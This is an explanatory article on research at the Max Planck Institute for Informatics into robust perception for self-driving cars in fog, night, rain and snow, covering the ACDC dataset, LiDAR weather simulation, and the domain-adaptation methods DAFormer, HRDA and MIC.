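# Distribution shift and domain adaptation research for autonomous systems at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics

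## The research group and the problem it worked on

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it has to handle in use. For autonomous vehicles, the usual causes are changes in weather, light and location. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that tries to reduce the resulting errors by adjusting a model to new conditions without a full new set of labelled training data. Dengxin Dai led a small group working on these problems at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (MPI-INF) in Saarbrücken, Germany, from August 2021 to January 2023. The group, Vision for Autonomous Systems, was part of Bernt Schiele's computer vision department and worked mainly on the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars.

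The group no longer exists, but the problem remains. Rain, fog and snow distort the signals from a vehicle's sensors. According to CINEA, an executive agency of the European Union, this also makes today's cars less safe, because they increasingly depend on automated emergency braking and speed control. ROADVIEW, a four-year European project with a budget of €9.7 million, presented its results on driving in such weather in August 2026. CCAM's announcement, *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, still describes low visibility as one of the greatest challenges for automated vehicles.

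### Why a daytime model fails in fog

Suppose an autonomous car is 50 metres from a pedestrian on a crossing. A neural network performs semantic segmentation on the camera image, assigning every pixel a class such as road, car or person. If it labels no pixels as "person" and no other sensor detects the pedestrian, the planning software receives no information that would make it brake for them.

The network learned its task from images that people had labelled by hand, most of them taken on clear days. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average error on such images small:

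$$R_S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct labels, $f_\theta(x)$ the network's output and $\ell$ the penalty for mistakes. $P_S$ describes the source domain, the conditions for which labelled training data exist. Performance on the road depends on the same average over $P_T$, the target domain, in which the model must work. Training does not limit this second average. A low error on the source domain carries over to the target domain if the two are alike, but may not otherwise.

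Images taken in fog differ from the clear-weather images used in training, and a standard optical formula gives a rough estimate of how much. Light from a pedestrian fades exponentially with distance, while the droplets scatter grey light towards the camera. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian at 50 metres keeps $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%, of the contrast with the background. The edges and textures that distinguish a person weaken by the same factor, and all colours shift towards the same grey. The network did not learn to respond to patterns that faint, so it may well label the pedestrian as building or road.

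Night degrades images differently. Sensor noise rises, headlights wash out parts of the image, and street lamps tint the rest. The sky, which is the bright area at the top of daytime images, turns black and looks much like an unlit facade, so brightness becomes a misleading cue for identifying it.

An ordinary network also gives no warning when it is wrong. It computes a score for each class at each pixel and rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Unless its designers added an option for "none of these", it always picks one of its classes, and that class can be wrong even when its score is far above the others.

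Adding LiDAR as a second sensor helps only partly. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. It emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. But fog droplets and snowflakes also reflect the pulses, which adds false points and weakens the signal from objects behind them.

Researchers usually measure the loss of accuracy in mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the overlap of predicted and true pixels by their union, then average over the classes. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 800 pixels as "person", 600 of them correctly, the union is 1,200 pixels and the score for that class is 50%. Averaging gives a small class such as "person" as much weight as "road", which is desirable for safety. But good scores in other classes can hide a sharp drop in one, so an assessor also needs the figures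 for each class.

### Which data exist, and when

Labelling every pixel of an image is expensive. An engineer with plenty of labelled images from fog could train a model on them, but otherwise the choice of method depends mostly on what unlabelled data are available and when they arrive.

A manufacturer can often send test cars out for a winter and collect many hours of unlabelled video. Training with labelled source data and unlabelled target data is called unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA). A common method is to train the model on predicted labels for the target images, called pseudo-labels. These typically come from a teacher model, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the trained model's weights, because the average is steadier than the model at any one moment. The danger is that the model trains on its own mistakes. DAFormer, one of the best-known methods from Dai's circle,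 uses pseudo-labels in this way.

A car sold in dozens of countries will end up in conditions that its makers never filmed. Domain generalization means training a model to work in new domains without any data from them, for instance by varying the appearance of the training images so much that the network stops relying on it. Without target data, engineers also can't directly check whether the training worked, so they have to test the model on other domains that stand in for the unknown one.

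In the remaining case, the data arrive only once the car is driving. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled data it receives in use, without the source data. Dai and colleagues gave data protection as one reason the source data may be unavailable by then. They also objected to the assumption in earlier work that the new domain stays the same once the car has entered it. A real drive can go from dusk into a tunnel and out into rain, and the group designed its method, CoTTA, for such changes.

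A single vehicle can encounter these situations one after another. When engineers know the target conditions in advance, it makes sense to adapt before deployment, while they can still test the result. An update on the road covers conditions that nobody foresaw, but there are no labels to check it against.

### Dai's group in Saarbrücken

Dai was already working on the subject in Switzerland. He is described in a biographical note in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) as a senior scientist at ETH Zurich and leader of TRACE-Zurich, a team that worked on autonomous driving with Toyota. Also listed in the note is a workshop on bad weather and night-time, Vision for All Seasons, so the series predates the Saarbrücken group, which continued to organise it. Schiele shared the interest and was a guest editor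 of a special issue of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* on adverse weather and lighting, which Dai, Tan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guest Editorial*.

The group started in August 2021. In the institute's report for 2021–2023, Dai listed one postdoctoral researcher, three doctoral students and three master's students, plus several people under joint supervision. He described the group's mission as "robust and scalable perception systems for real-world applications" and divided its work into three areas. One area, which shared its name with the workshops, dealt with bad weather and poor light. It produced the ACDC image dataset and simulations of fog and snowfall for LiDAR. Another area was domain adaptation in general.

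The third area, learning with time-efficient labels, aimed to reduce the cost of labelling. For a dataset called ScribbleKITTI, annotators drew rough scribbles on LiDAR point clouds instead of labelling every point. With 8% of the points labelled, the accompanying training method reached up to 95.7% of the performance achieved with full labelling. If a few scribbles per scene are enough, a manufacturer that cannot afford to label its target-domain data fully may still be able to afford some labels.

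Industry paid for part of the work. In 2022, Toyota gave €137,183 for research on models that perform several tasks at once, and Meta gave $50,000 for robust object detection. Dai also reported a €300,000 share of an unnamed €7.3 million EU Horizon project, under the heading of robust visual perception for autonomous driving. The most likely match is ELSA (*European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*), which Research.fi lists at €7,434,059. ELSA began in 2022, included autonomous driving among its six use cases, and was coordinated by the CISPA research centre, the institute's neighbour on the Saarbrücken campus. However, Research.fi lists only €231,250 for the whole Max Planck Society, which is less than the share Dai reported, so the match is plausible but uncertain.

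In 2022 Dai won the German Pattern Recognition Award, a €5,000 prize for researchers up to the age of 35. On its *German Pattern Recognition Award* page, the German Association for Pattern Recognition (DAGM) says he won for his work on scalable and robust perception across domains, weather, lighting and types of sensor. Schiele chaired DAGM at the time, so the prize may not be a fully independent judgement of the work.

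Dai left the department in January 2023, after about a year and a half, and moved to Huawei. Joint papers continued to appear after he left. His page on the institute's website lists work up to 2025, including a synthetic driving dataset from that year called RealDriveSim.

### Whose work it is

The same page lists 24 publications for 2022, more than a group with one postdoc and three doctoral students writes in a year. At least twelve have first authors whom the institute's report lists at ETH Zurich, including the papers on DAFormer, CoTTA and snowfall simulation. They count as MPI-INF work because Dai was a co-author. For all the research on adverse weather, the report lists Dai as the only investigator from Saarbrücken, alongside Luc Van Gool, Martin Hahner and Christos Sakaridis in Zurich.

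ACDC and the fog simulation appeared at a conference in October 2021, two months after the group began, so most of the research behind them must have been done before the group existed.

Other papers did come out of Saarbrücken. Zhi Li, a doctoral student in the department, wrote with Shaoshuai Shi, Schiele and Dai about test-time adaptation for depth estimation, which infers distances from a single camera image. Anurag Das, another doctoral student there, worked on domain adaptation with a small number of easily produced labels. Shi, Li Jiang, Dai and Schiele built the Motion Transformer, which predicts where other road users will go and won the robotaxi company Waymo's 2022 motion prediction challenge, though its subject is not distribution shift. The research is most fairly described as a Zurich–Saarbrücken collaboration with Dai as the link. Much of the expertise was always outside Saarbrücken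 and remained in the field after he left.

### Adapting to a change, or knowing when not to trust the model

Dai started from the observation that people adjust to a new environment without effort, while a robot's perception fails outside the fairly fixed setting of its training. On that view, a reliable system is one that adapts. Schiele worked on this with Dai, and also did separate research on robustness with David Stutz, Yong Guo and Max Losch. They studied how much an image can change before a fixed model fails, and whether anyone can guarantee that limit.

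The robustness researchers mostly used artificial corruptions, such as added noise, as a stand-in for the shifts a model will face after deployment. Corruptions are easy to produce, anyone can repeat the test, and the old labels stay valid because the image still shows the same object. Guo, Stutz and Schiele, for example, found that vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image in small patches, lose much of their accuracy when noise covers only 10% of the patches. They then trained the networks to produce similar internal features for clean and damaged images, which improved robustness on several standard benchmarks, though these contained images of everyday objects rather than street scenes in fog.

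Research from the same department gives some reason to doubt that artificial noise is a good substitute for real driving conditions. Margret Keuper, an affiliated group leader, tested networks on blurred images with Patrick Müller and Alexander Braun. Robustness tests often imitate an out-of-focus lens with a simple disk-shaped blur, but real lenses produce other shapes that vary with the wavelength of the light and the position in the image. Across many networks, accuracy under realistic blur differed strongly from accuracy under disk-shaped blur. If results for one kind of blur don't reliably predict results for another, a test with artificial noise can hardly show how a car will perform on a wet road at night.

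The robustness group also wanted guarantees and uncertainty estimates that help a user judge when to trust a prediction, which adaptation does not supply. Stutz worked with researchers at DeepMind on conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. In the basic form, an engineer sets aside some labelled examples, records the model's score for the correct class in each, and picks a threshold that, say, 90% of those scores reach. For a new image, the system returns every class whose score reaches the threshold, and the set contains the true class with a probability of about 90%. An unclear image tends to give a larger set, which can serve as a warning. Stutz and colleagues built this step into training and obtained smaller sets while keeping the guarantee.

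But the guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the examples set aside. If an engineer calibrates on clear days and the car then drives into fog, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Certified robustness, which Losch, Stutz and colleagues worked on, has a similar limit. It guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction, but fog can exceed that size because it changes nearly every pixel at once.

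Each approach lacks what the other has. Dai and his co-authors measured accuracy on real images of fog, night, rain and snow, but an adapted model has no bound on its errors, and a driver can't use an average score to identify which prediction to doubt. The two approaches overlap somewhat, because ACDC also marks image regions whose content is uncertain, so researchers can test whether a model's uncertainty estimates are high in the right places.

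## Obtaining test and training data for bad weather

Testing how well a model works in fog requires foggy images with correct labels, and in 2021 there were very few. BDD100K, a large driving dataset, had pixel-level labels for 10,000 images. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) went through these images by hand and found 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow. Only 23 were foggy, and the labels contained severe errors. The researchers therefore recorded and labelled their own dataset, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences.

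### How ACDC was built

ACDC contains 4,006 labelled images: 1,000 each for fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 for night. The team filmed them over several days of driving in Switzerland, with an ordinary action camera at the windscreen. Each recording had only one bad condition, so the fog footage comes from dry days, and the team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. The intense conditions make ACDC a hard test, but it leaves out combinations such as fog at night, which real cars will encounter.

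The team also drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS readings to match each bad-weather image to a clear-weather image of the same place from roughly the same viewpoint.

The clear partner images help annotators label what bad weather hides. In the first stage, an annotator saw only the bad-weather image and labelled the pixels whose class was certain. In the second, the annotator also had the clear partner and the original video, and used them to fill gaps and correct mistakes. For example, the clear image can show that a strip of snow covers road rather than pavement. Only the video can help with a pedestrian who was no longer there on the second drive. Pixels that remained unclear got no label and don't count in the evaluation.

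Comparing the labels from the two stages also produces a mask of uncertain regions. It contains the pixels whose labels changed between stages, because the bad-weather image alone was not enough to identify them. The process took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset.

The labels use the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, a dataset of clear-weather street scenes that Schiele helped to create. Both datasets come from central Europe, so location should matter little in comparisons between them. For each condition, there are 400 training images, about 100 validation images and 500 test images, and no place appears in more than one set. The labels of the 2,000 test images are secret, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test set. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues at ETH Zurich later built MUSES, a dataset of 2,500 labelled images with synchronised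 recordings from other sensors.

### A score that gives credit for declining to answer

The score used with ACDC's masks comes from *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, and it extends the ordinary intersection over union. A model may now leave a pixel unlabelled if its confidence is below some threshold. For one class, the score is

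$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

For the class "person", $TP$ counts the person pixels the model labelled correctly, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly labelled "person", and $FN$ the person pixels it assigned to another class. $TI$ counts the person pixels it left unlabelled inside the uncertain regions, and $FI$ those it left unlabelled elsewhere, where a human could identify them.

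Suppose a pedestrian at night covers 100 pixels. Headlights illuminate 60 of them, and the mask marks the other 40, which are dark, as uncertain. A model labels 50 of the lit pixels and 10 of the dark ones as "person" and the remaining 40 as "building". It also mistakes 20 pixels of a post for a person. If it labels everything, its score is $60/(60+20+40)$, or 50%. If a threshold leaves all 40 dark pixels unlabelled, $TP$ falls to 50 and $FN$ to 10, but $TI$ rises to 40, and the score becomes $90/120$, or 75%. A higher threshold that also removes the labels from 30 of the correctly labelled lit pixels lowers the score to 50%.

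Some threshold is guaranteed to produce this kind of gain if the model is less confident about every uncertain pixel than about every clear one and gets at least one uncertain pixel wrong. ACDC's benchmark averages the score over thresholds from 0 to 1, so a model's result doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold.

The networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested were far from meeting that condition. DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, scored 70.0% when it labelled every pixel, but 67.8% when its own class scores were used as the measure of confidence. Part of that loss probably comes from the averaging, because at the highest thresholds a network discards many clear pixels that it had labelled correctly. But another network, trained specifically to recognise the uncertain regions, also scored slightly lower than it would have by labelling every pixel. If DeepLabv3+ had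 identified the uncertain regions exactly, it would have scored 73.3% overall, and 67.1% instead of 59.2% at night.

The score has a weakness for safety work because it gives an unlabelled pixel in an uncertain region as much credit as a correctly labelled one. In the example above, the model that scores 75% recognises fewer of the pedestrian's pixels than the model that scores 50%. A planner would slow down for an unlabelled patch only if its designers had programmed it to.

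### How far clear-weather models fell

The table gives the ordinary mIoU, in percent, of two networks on the ACDC test images. One version of each network was trained on Cityscapes and the other on ACDC's 1,600 training images.

| Condition | DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | DeepLabv3+, ACDC | HRNet, Cityscapes | HRNet, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 74.7 |
| Night | 25.0 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 65.3 |
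| Rain | 50.0 | 74.1 | 44.8 | 77.7 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 69.6 | 35.1 | 76.3 |
| All | 41.6 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes itself, so it lost more than half of its accuracy in bad conditions, and training on ACDC restored most of it. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on both datasets, it lost no accuracy in clear weather, scoring 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC. HRNet was the weaker of the two networks before training on bad weather and the stronger one afterward, so an engineer who compares networks in fog before training them on bad weather may choose the wrong one.

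These figures probably overstate the effect of the weather somewhat, because the camera also differed from the one used for Cityscapes. The 2021 labels did not cover the clear-weather partner images, so nobody could measure how much the change of camera alone reduced accuracy. DeepLabv3+ trained only on ACDC's fog images also improved in rain, from 50.0% to 63.5%, and at night, from 25.0% to 40.7%. These gains may come partly from general robustness and partly from familiarity with the camera.

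The averages also hide large differences between classes. With a separate DeepLabv3+ model trained for each condition, the average score was almost as high in fog (68.7%) as in snow (70.5%), but the score for the class "person" was 53.5% in fog and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest this is because distant people cover few pixels and fog also removes their contrast.

DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 38.0% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 47.1% with 100 ACDC training labels, and 55.3% with all 1,600. The first 100 images, which took about 330 hours to annotate, therefore brought more than half of the improvement. Unlabelled images helped less at the time. Of eight unsupervised domain adaptation methods, all older than DAFormer, only two beat the unadapted network. The best, FDA, which uses a Fourier transform to make source images look like the target domain, reached 45.7%.

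### Adding fog to a clear LiDAR scan

ACDC covers only cameras. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) took real LiDAR scans from clear days and calculated what the sensor would have measured in fog. They therefore needed no new recordings and could keep the existing labels.

For each laser pulse, a LiDAR measures how much light comes back over time, and it usually reports the distance of the strongest echo. Fog changes the received power in two ways:

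$$P_{\text{fog}}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0}\,P_{\text{clear}}(R) + P_{\text{soft}}(R)$$

Here $R_0$ is the distance to the solid object and $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog. The first term is the original echo, weakened on the way out and back. At a visibility of 100 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.03, and the echo from a pedestrian 50 metres away drops to 5% of its strength. A camera loses less light because the light it records crosses the fog only once.

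The second term is the light that the droplets scatter back. The droplets fill the whole path to the object, so their echo is spread out, with a peak fairly close to the car. This term has no exact formula, so the simulation computes it numerically in steps of 10 centimetres.

The program then compares the two peaks for every point in the scan. If the solid object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place and only its recorded brightness falls. If the fog's echo is stronger, the object is lost, and the program moves the point along the beam to the fog's peak. It also multiplies the new distance by a random factor between one half and two, because otherwise all the false points would lie on a circle around the sensor.

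In real scans of a foggy road with a hill on one side and open land on the other, false points appear almost only on the open side. In the model, this happens because the hill is near enough for its echo to be stronger than the fog's. The simulation reproduces this pattern, but an earlier one by Mario Bijelic and colleagues, fitted to measurements in a 30-metre fog chamber, does not.

To test whether the artificial fog was useful, Hahner and colleagues trained five object detectors, programs that draw a 3D box around each car, cyclist and pedestrian. All training scans came from the clear-weather part of Seeing Through Fog, a dataset that Bijelic's team had published in 2020. They tested the detectors on scenes from the same dataset, with 786 in real dense fog, 946 in real light fog and 1,847 in clear weather. They measured average precision, which is high if a detector finds most objects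 with few false alarms. The table shows it in percent for cars of moderate difficulty. "None" means training on clear scans only, and each arrow points from that result to the result with the new simulation.

| Detector | Dense fog: none | Dense fog: Bijelic's simulation | Dense fog: new simulation | Light fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 70.2 → 71.0 | 77.1 → 76.8 |
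| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 71.5 → 70.8 | 76.5 → 76.6 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 70.1 → 69.6 | 75.2 → 76.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 73.8 → 73.9 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 68.5 → 69.0 | 74.6 → 74.6 |

Training with the new simulation gave the best results for cars in dense fog with all five detectors, and barely reduced performance in clear weather. It also beat deleting every point that does not appear in both the strongest and the last echo of a pulse, a method that needs no retraining. In light fog the results were mixed. For pedestrians in dense fog, three detectors improved and two got about one point worse. The dense-fog scenes contain only 28 cyclists, too few for firm conclusions.

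The gains are still small compared with the drop in accuracy. Detectors trained on clear scans scored 31 to 39 points lower for cars in dense fog than in clear weather, and training with the simulation recovered between 1.0 and 4.6 points. The test scenes differ between the two conditions, so fog may not account for the whole gap. No training can recover some of the loss, because if no pulse returns from a car, the scan contains no trace of it.

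The simulation also relied partly on real fog data. Hahner and colleagues set one value, the reflectivity of solid objects, by hand so that the simulated brightness resembled the foggy scans in Seeing Through Fog. A manufacturer with a different sensor would probably need at least a few foggy recordings to do the same.

### Snowflakes and wet roads

Snow needs a different model because flakes are large enough to block part of a single laser beam. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) places virtual flakes at random around the sensor and models them as opaque, non-overlapping spheres. The snowfall rate, up to 2.5 millimetres per hour, determines their number and sizes.

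For each beam, the program finds the flakes in its path and calculates the fraction of the beam that each intercepts, allowing for flakes that are behind others. Only the remainder reaches the car or wall beyond. An echo's strength is proportional to the fraction of the beam that the object intercepts, and falls with the square of the distance. If a flake 5 metres away covers 1% of the beam, and a car 50 metres away receives the other 99%, the two echoes are about equally strong, assuming both surfaces reflect equally well. The program adds up all the echoes and keeps the highest peak. If that peak belongs to a flake, a false point replaces the real one in the scan. Beams with no flake in the way are left unchanged, whereas an earlier simulation called LISA weakened every point according to its distance.

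Snowfall usually comes with wet roads, which the group found were the main reason points on the road surface went missing in Seeing Through Fog. A film of water reflects much of the pulse forward, away from the car. The simulation uses the standard laws of refraction and reflection to calculate how much light enters the water, bounces between the asphalt and the water's surface, and escapes towards the sensor. It then blends the dry and wet values according to the depth of the water.

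On the real snowy scans in Seeing Through Fog, detectors trained with this simulation consistently outperformed those trained on clear scans or with competing simulations, without performing worse in clear weather. However, the evidence for both fog and snow is limited to one dataset and one model of LiDAR sensor, and the calculation directly uses sensor properties such as pulse length and beam width.

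### When artificial data can replace real data

For testing, the best evidence comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025). The University of Mannheim team includes Margret Keuper, who also tested realistic blur. They tested many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, each on both Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of medium-strength artificial damage and the real images in ACDC. If artificial damage is a good substitute, networks that do well on one test should do well on the other.

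On average they did. The correlation between the mean artificial score and the ACDC score was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Individual conditions differed widely:

| Artificial damage | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though it looks unlike real snow. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and pasting semi-transparent pictures of frost over the image did much better. The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the usual brightness test makes images lighter.

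Agnihotri and colleagues infer from the high average correlation that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and reaches the same conclusion. That conclusion goes too far for cars. Fog and night are among the conditions that matter most, and for these the artificial tests explain only about 12% and 7% of the variation between networks. A correlation also concerns only how the networks rank, so it can help an engineer choose the better of two models but can't establish whether that model recognises enough pedestrians. Researchers also needed the real images in ACDC to find out that they could trust artificial snow but not artificial fog.

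Artificial training data raise a separate problem because they can lack flaws that real photographs contain. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared image classifiers trained on real and computer-generated pictures. Adding artificial snow to the test images reduced the accuracy of a ResNet50 network trained on real photographs from 80.1% to 44.3%, and that of one trained on generated images from 42.9% to 7.1%. The first network probably coped better because it had learned from photographs that already contained some noise and blur. The LiDAR simulations partly avoid this problem because they start from real scans and change only what the weather would change.

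Fully synthetic scenes have since become more ambitious. *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Dai and a researcher at MPI-INF, offers matching camera and LiDAR data with labels for up to 64 classes. It reports better results than with earlier synthetic datasets, but that comparison does not show whether synthetic data can replace real data. Success with synthetic images may also not carry over to bad weather. When Sakaridis and colleagues compared adaptation methods, those that adapted best from computer-generated to real streets were often not the best at adapting from clear weather to ACDC.

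Engineers on a limited budget can sensibly use simulation to enlarge a training set, especially for LiDAR. They should spend their annotation money first on real images taken in fog and at night, using some for training and a separate set for the final test.

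## Training a model for new conditions before it is deployed

After DAFormer, Dai and his collaborators developed two more methods for unsupervised domain adaptation. HRDA builds on DAFormer, and MIC builds on HRDA. Lukas Hoyer, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, was first author of all three papers.

### Self-training with a teacher model

The methods share a basic recipe, which Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023), in *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies*, set out in full:

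$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{k=1}^{N_S} H\big(f_\theta(x^S_k),\, y^S_k\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{k=1}^{N_T} q_k\, H\big(f_\theta(x^T_k),\, p_k\big)$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the network gives the stated label a low score. The first sum covers the source images $x^S$ with their labels $y^S$, and the second covers the target images $x^T$ with their pseudo-labels $p$. Each pixel's pseudo-label is the class that the teacher model scores highest. After each training step, each teacher weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the matching weight in the network being trained, so the teacher mostly reflects the last few thousand steps.

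The weight $q$ is the share of pixels in the image for which the teacher's top score exceeds 0.968. If 60% of the pixels pass, every pixel in that image is weighted by 0.6. This reduces the influence of images with many low-scoring pixels, but it can't reduce the influence of one bad region relative to the rest of the image, so a strip of snow that the teacher labels wrongly counts as much as a correctly labelled car beside it.

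The teacher network receives the original image, while the network in training receives a version with changed colours, blur and regions pasted in from another image. To match the teacher's output, the network in training must rely on cues that survive these changes.

### DAFormer, HRDA and MIC

Most earlier research on adaptation used DeepLabV2, a network from 2017. Hoyer and his co-authors tested whether a newer network would adapt better. DeepLabV3+ scored higher than DeepLabV2 when trained with target labels (75.6% versus 72.1%), but no higher after adaptation without them (53.7% versus 54.2%). SegFormer, which uses a Transformer to extract image features, reached 58.2% after adaptation. DAFormer combines SegFormer's encoder with a new decoder that uses context at several levels of detail.

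A more powerful network can also fit the source images too closely, so DAFormer adds three training strategies. One is rare class sampling, which trains the network more often on source images that contain uncommon classes. If a class $k$ covers a fraction $\omega_k$ of all source pixels, the program picks it with a probability proportional to $e^{(1-\omega_k)/T}$ and then draws an image that contains it. DAFormer sets $T = 0.01$, which makes it pick a class covering 0.5% of pixels about 20 times as often as one covering 3.5%.

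Another strategy preserves what the network learned earlier from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers noticed that the network could recognise trains early in the new training but then lost the ability. They therefore penalise it when its internal features move too far from the original ones, but only for objects such as cars and trains, because ImageNet has few labels for categories such as road or sky. The remaining strategy, warm-up, gradually increases the size of the weight updates over the first 1,500 of 40,000 training steps.

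Adaptation needs several networks and images in memory at once, so most methods either shrink the images, which erases distant pedestrians, or crop them to small pieces, which removes the surroundings. HRDA uses a large crop at half resolution and a smaller crop from inside it at full resolution. A learned weighting combines the two predictions region by region, usually giving more weight to the large crop for a wide pavement and to the detailed crop for a pole.

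*MIC* (Hoyer, Dai and colleagues, 2022) targets classes that look alike, such as road and pavement. The method blanks out 70% of the target image in square patches and trains the network to predict labels for the whole image, including the hidden parts. For example, to predict a hidden cyclist, the network has to use the visible bicycle and helmet. The teacher receives the full image and provides the pseudo-labels. This adds a third term to the training objective, with the same kind of confidence weight.

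The next table shows how the mIoU on Cityscapes rose as the researchers added these parts. The labelled images came from GTA, a set of 24,966 street scenes from a computer game. The two columns give the mIoU with and without unlabelled Cityscapes images in training.

| Version | With target images | Without target images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2, basic training | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| + warm-up | 54.2 | 34.3 |
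| + Transformer (SegFormer) | 58.2 | 45.6 |
| + rare class sampling and ImageNet features | 66.2 | 50.7 |
| + steadier pseudo-labels | 67.0 | – |
| + new decoder (full DAFormer) | 68.3 | 51.6 |
| + HRDA | 73.8 | 55.5 |
| + MIC | 75.9 | – |

Warm-up takes a few lines of code, yet it added more to the adapted score than the Transformer did. Hiding patches is the most important part of MIC. When Hoyer and colleagues added MIC to DAFormer but left the images whole, the score dropped from 70.6% to 50.6%. They also hid one large patch at a time from the trained networks and scored only the predictions inside it. MIC scored 52.5% on this test and HRDA 22.8%, so the training taught the network to use context.

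HRDA gains accuracy but loses speed, which matters in a car. On graphics cards from 2018, DAFormer processed 8.6 images per second and HRDA processed 0.8. At HRDA's rate, a car driving at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres between images. MIC adds nothing to the running time because the masking happens only in training.

### Results in bad weather

For ACDC, the labelled source images came from Cityscapes and the unlabelled target images from ACDC's training set. The table compares the methods with ADVENT, an adaptation method from 2019, and also lists the ACDC scores for four classes.

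| Method | GTA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC | Road | Person | Rider | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVENT | 45.5 | 32.7 | 72.9 | 32.6 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| DAFormer | 68.3 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 32.6 | 35.1 |
| HRDA | 73.8 | 68.0 | 88.3 | 68.8 | 45.7 | 36.7 |
| MIC with HRDA | 75.9 | 70.4 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 49.4 | 40.5 |

MIC's 70.4% is slightly above the 70.0% that DeepLabv3+ reached in 2021 after training on ACDC's labels. This is partly because MIC used a newer network, which would also do better with labels. On the game-to-Cityscapes task, DAFormer with MIC, trained without target labels, reached 90.6% of the score the same network achieved with full target labels.

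The adapted networks still recognized riders and fences poorly. Cyclists and motorcyclists are among the people a car most needs to detect, but the score for riders with MIC was still below 50%. Hoyer and colleagues also found that the networks failed on snow-covered pavements, confused sky, trees and buildings in dark areas, and performed poorly on blurred moving objects. They concluded that such methods were not yet reliable enough for safe use in self-driving cars, and that engineers would still need labels from the target domain for the cases that fail.

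Relying on context can also cause errors. A network that has learned to associate people with pavements and riders with bicycles may be worse at recognising someone lying in the road. The researchers acknowledged that MIC might be more vulnerable to objects in unusual surroundings, but ACDC tests this very little because it consists of ordinary traffic scenes.

### How self-training goes wrong

DAFormer's average on ACDC was far above ADVENT's, but its score for road in the table above was much lower, even though road is the largest and seemingly easiest class. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 71.9% for road with a DeepLabV2 that had no adaptation, so DAFormer did worse on road than a weaker network that had not been adapted.

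False pseudo-labels are the most likely cause of DAFormer's low scores on road and sky. Refign, a method from ETH Zurich, corrects pseudo-labels using ACDC's clear-weather partner images. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, adding Refign to DAFormer raised the score for road from 56.9% to 89.5% and for sky from 45.8% to 95.7%. The network could evidently recognise both in bad weather once it had better labels to learn from. A manufacturer can collect similar partner images by driving its test routes again on a clear day.

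Errors persist because the teacher is an average of the network it teaches. If both misclassify snow-covered pavement as road, training reinforces the error and raises the confidence weight. Hoyer and colleagues saw a version of this at the edges of the Cityscapes images, where the car carrying the camera and distortions from image processing are visible. The pseudo-labels there drifted and harmed the rest, so the researchers manually excluded the top 15 and bottom 120 rows of pixels.

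MIC seems robust to random label errors, but this may not extend to systematic ones. When its developers gave randomly chosen regions the wrong class, the quality of the pseudo-labels fell by 38 points but the final score fell by only 4. Random errors partly cancel out because the same kind of region gets a different wrong label each time. If the teacher mislabels every snowy pavement in the same way, the errors don't cancel out and the network learns them.

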